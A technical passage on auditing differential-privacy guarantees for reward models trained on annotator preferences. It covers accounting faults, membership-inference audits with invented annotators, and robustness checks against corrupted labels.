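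The neighbour relation is easy to overlook. Changing a comparison amounts to removing one and adding another, so by the group privacy rule the developer's guarantee weakens to ε = 5.3 and δ = 0.00015 for a changed comparison. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) list unclear neighbour relations among the recurring problems in privacy software. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One was in Opacus, a library for private training, which sets a training parameter from the exact size of the dataset, even though that size is private if neighbours differ by adding or removing a record.

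A recomputed ε should include the privacy loss from the test. Counting only the loss from the noisy gradients would give about 1.6 for this run. Cebere and colleagues found a similar omission in MOSTLY AI's synthetic-data software, which could run two private procedures on the same column and count the loss from only one.

### Reading the pass rate

The developer can publish the pass rate without further privacy loss, because it is computed from noisy margins that the accounting already covers. If the rate is near zero, the tests used privacy budget without benefit, and almost every step had 71% more noise variance than in a run with the same privacy loss and no test. The break-even pass rate, calculated earlier, is 56%.

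A high pass rate can be suspicious too. A new reward model should fail the test at τ = 0.5, so if the record shows passes from the first step, the actual settings probably differ from the reported ones.

When F adjusts automatically, the pass rate mostly reflects the adjustment rule until F reaches its limit. F minus the noisy margin is a better guide because it estimates the number of long gradients in a batch, as long as there are fewer than F.

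Suppose F is fixed and the test has been passing on 75% of steps. Chance alone would rarely bring the passes in 100 steps below 62, so a fall to 40 needs an explanation. If the developer is still collecting labels, the newest ones may be hostile. With a fixed dataset, random sampling draws hostile labels at the same rate throughout, so a sudden fall is more likely to come from a change in the model, such as an update that was too large. Or the batches may not be random, and the program has reached a block of unusual labels.

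### Faults that void the proof

Many training programs shuffle the data and split it into equal batches, while the privacy accountant assumes that each comparison enters each batch independently. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by attacking image classifiers. At a claimed ε of 1, the attacks showed a privacy loss of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, the estimate was 0.96, which neither shows a violation nor rules one out. Two variants of shuffling leaked more. At a claimed ε of 0.1, shuffling the data only partially gave an estimate of 0.29, and forming the batches before shuffling gave 1.00.

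Many of these gaps appeared only with small batches and strong attackers, but differential privacy should hold against strong attackers. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the gap can be substantial when training makes several passes through the data, and describes a practical way to sample correctly at scale.

Batches that are all the same size indicate this fault. With independent sampling, batch sizes average 256 comparisons and typically vary by about 16 either way. Exact batch sizes are private, so an inspector should check them on the developer's premises or in a rehearsal on public data.

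The proof also fails if outsiders can see the exact safety margin, which can happen if a developer logs it beside the noisy one for debugging and then shares the log. One more long gradient lowers the exact margin by one, with no noise to hide the change. A column that never goes below zero is a sign of an exact margin, because a noisy margin is negative about half the time when the true margin is zero. Sharing exact losses or gradient norms causes the same problem.

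If the developer chose τ after looking at the private gradients, the stated ε does not account for that use of the data. An oddly precise τ, such as 0.4873, is a reason to ask how the developer chose it. A good answer would be a settings file dated before the run, together with the public data used to choose the value.

A guarantee for each annotator actually applies to each account, so someone with several accounts gets weaker protection. In the run with 13,000 annotators, a person with three accounts would have ε = 8.1 and δ = 0.002 instead of ε = 2.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Shared payment details or devices can reveal accounts that belong to the same person. The developer should merge accounts using only those records, because matching accounts by similar answers would be another use of the private labels.

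Cleaning the labels before the private step can also weaken the guarantee, as when the majority filter tripled ε. A gap between the number of labels collected and the number used is a sign of this problem. Cebere and colleagues found the opposite fault in SmartNoise, which cleaned the data but then ran its calculation on the uncleaned original. An outlier could then change the result by far more than the noise was scaled to cover.

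Even correctly scaled noise can fail to protect privacy because computers store numbers with limited precision. Tumult's *Tiny bits matter* explains that some outputs may then be possible with one dataset but not with its neighbour. In 2012, Ilya Mironov found this flaw in simple implementations of Laplace noise. Code that draws the noise with a general-purpose numerical library is a warning sign. The safety margin is a whole number, so the developer can add whole-number noise to it instead. At b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁸, the noisy margin would then have to reach 19 to pass.

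Cebere and colleagues offer a lightweight tool that can catch several of these faults. It runs the program on two small neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers. In the second run, each noise-adding step returns the output it gave in the first, so everything that should not depend on private data should be identical in both runs. Any difference means that private data have bypassed the noise. The tool also checks that the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, which is 1 for the safety margin. It covers only the datasets and program paths that its user tries.

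### Testing the guarantee with invented annotators

An auditor attacks the trained model to find out how much it leaks. Suppose a developer claims ε = 2.7 for each of 13,000 annotators. The auditor invents one more annotator and sets their 100 labels by coin toss, so a model trained without those labels should predict them no better than chance. The auditor then trains 1,000 models, 500 with the invented annotator and 500 without. For each model, an attacker checks how well it predicts the 100 labels and guesses "present" if the score is above a cutoff.

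Let D be the share of correct detections and A the share of false alarms. Differential privacy requires D ≤ e^ε·A + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln[(D − δ)/A].

If the attacker detects the annotator in 200 of the 500 models and raises 50 false alarms on the other 500, the rates are 40% and 10%, and the formula gives a bound of 1.39. Some of that could be luck, so the auditor uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for detections, 35.7%, and the upper end for false alarms, 13.0%. This lowers the bound to 1.0. Annamalai and colleagues also do the mirror-image calculation, which starts from missed detections, and keep the larger result.

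| Detections out of 500 | False alarms out of 500 | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 350 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 4.9 |

The first two results are compatible with the claim of 2.7. The third would refute it, since a lower bound above the claimed value shows a violation (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, 2026). The last row is the highest lower bound that 1,000 runs can give, even if the attacker is always right. The auditor has to choose the cutoff before the final count. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits privacy for whole users, chooses it using a separate portion of the results.

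An audit of propose-test-release needs more than one kind of invented annotator. Under the earlier assumptions, once the model has learned a gap of 2, an annotator who labels by coin toss produces an average gradient of length 0.063, just above τ = 0.06. The trainer would drop this annotator whenever the test passed, so the model would learn little from the labels. The auditor should also try an annotator who contradicts the model on only 40% of comparisons, which keeps the average gradient below τ. The attacker should see the noisy margins as well as the model, because the guarantee covers both.

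Training 1,000 models is often too expensive. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative of inserting many test examples, called canaries, into a single run. The canaries can interfere with one another and weaken the audit. With 301 real annotators, a hundred invented ones would also make up a quarter of the total and distort the model.

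*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that inserts nothing into the training data. Another model, such as an earlier checkpoint, generates alternative labels, and the attacker tries to tell these from the real ones. The audit can overestimate the leak if the generated labels are unrealistic. The paper tests it on advertising and image data, not on preferences.

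### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

Audits of language models usually find much less leakage than the guarantee allows. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed canaries that an attacker could detect 49.6% of the time in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 1% false alarms, compared with 4.2% for earlier canaries. Even so, for a model trained at ε = 4, they could show a privacy loss of only about 1. *UniAud* (2025) gives comparable figures at ε = 4 of about 1.3 for earlier attacks that see only the model's outputs, and 2.2 for attacks with access to its internals.

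The true privacy loss could lie anywhere between the audit's result and the proven bound, and a low result may simply mean that the attack was weak. For example, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. They found worrying leakage using canaries that a language model had written at high randomness, but not using any older type of canary, so an auditor with only the older types would have approved the run.

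Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from four models. When the models were trained without differential privacy, the attack recovered at least half of the values that had appeared ten times in training from two of them. When they were trained at ε = 5, it recovered none from any of the four, even values that had appeared 50 times. That is reassuring about this attack, but the privacy guarantee covers a single record, and by the group privacy rule it excludes nothing once a value appears in four records. Extracting an exact phone number is also much harder than detecting which way an annotator leans across a hundred labels.

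### Corrupting the labels on purpose

To check robustness, the developer can reverse all the labels from a randomly chosen share of annotators and train again with the same settings. This is closer to the threat from paid participants than scattering the same number of flips across all annotators, as Wang and colleagues did. The table gives the expected pass rates if the model has learned a true gap of 2, with F fixed at 64 and batches averaging 256 comparisons.

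| Annotators reversed | Average number of long gradients | Steps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | 99.6% |
| 2% | 34 | 97% |
| 5% | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 50 | 31% |
| 20% | 70 | Under 1% |

If the pass rate is far below 99.6% before any reversals, the data may already contain hostile labels, or honest annotators may disagree more than a gap of 2 implies.

The developer should measure accuracy on unaltered labels from people outside the training data, and also train plain DP-SGD with the same label reversals and the same ε. If plain DP-SGD loses no more accuracy, the test is not worth using. With 3,000 held-out comparisons, chance alone can move an accuracy figure by nearly two percentage points, so the developer should repeat the run at each corruption rate with several random choices of annotators. Accuracy that rises with corruption, as it did on handwritten digits, suggests that trimming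 is removing useful honest examples from the clean data. Random reversals are also easier to withstand than attackers who target particular subjects or try to make the test fail.

Accuracy for each group of annotators matters as much as overall accuracy. If a group supplies 5% of the held-out comparisons and its accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by only one point. Near and colleagues warn that privacy noise affects small groups more, so the developer should report accuracy by group even when nobody suspects an attack. Publishing these figures with differential privacy uses more of the privacy budget than publishing overall accuracy. For a group with 150 held-out comparisons, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 could shift the result by 20 points, while at ε = 1 the shift would usually be under two points.

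A public dataset that identifies each annotator by a code, such as Community Alignment, is best for all this. Four corruption rates with four random choices each make 16 runs. If the developer used the private comparisons and published the results, the accounting would have to cover another 19,000 steps, which would raise ε above 8.
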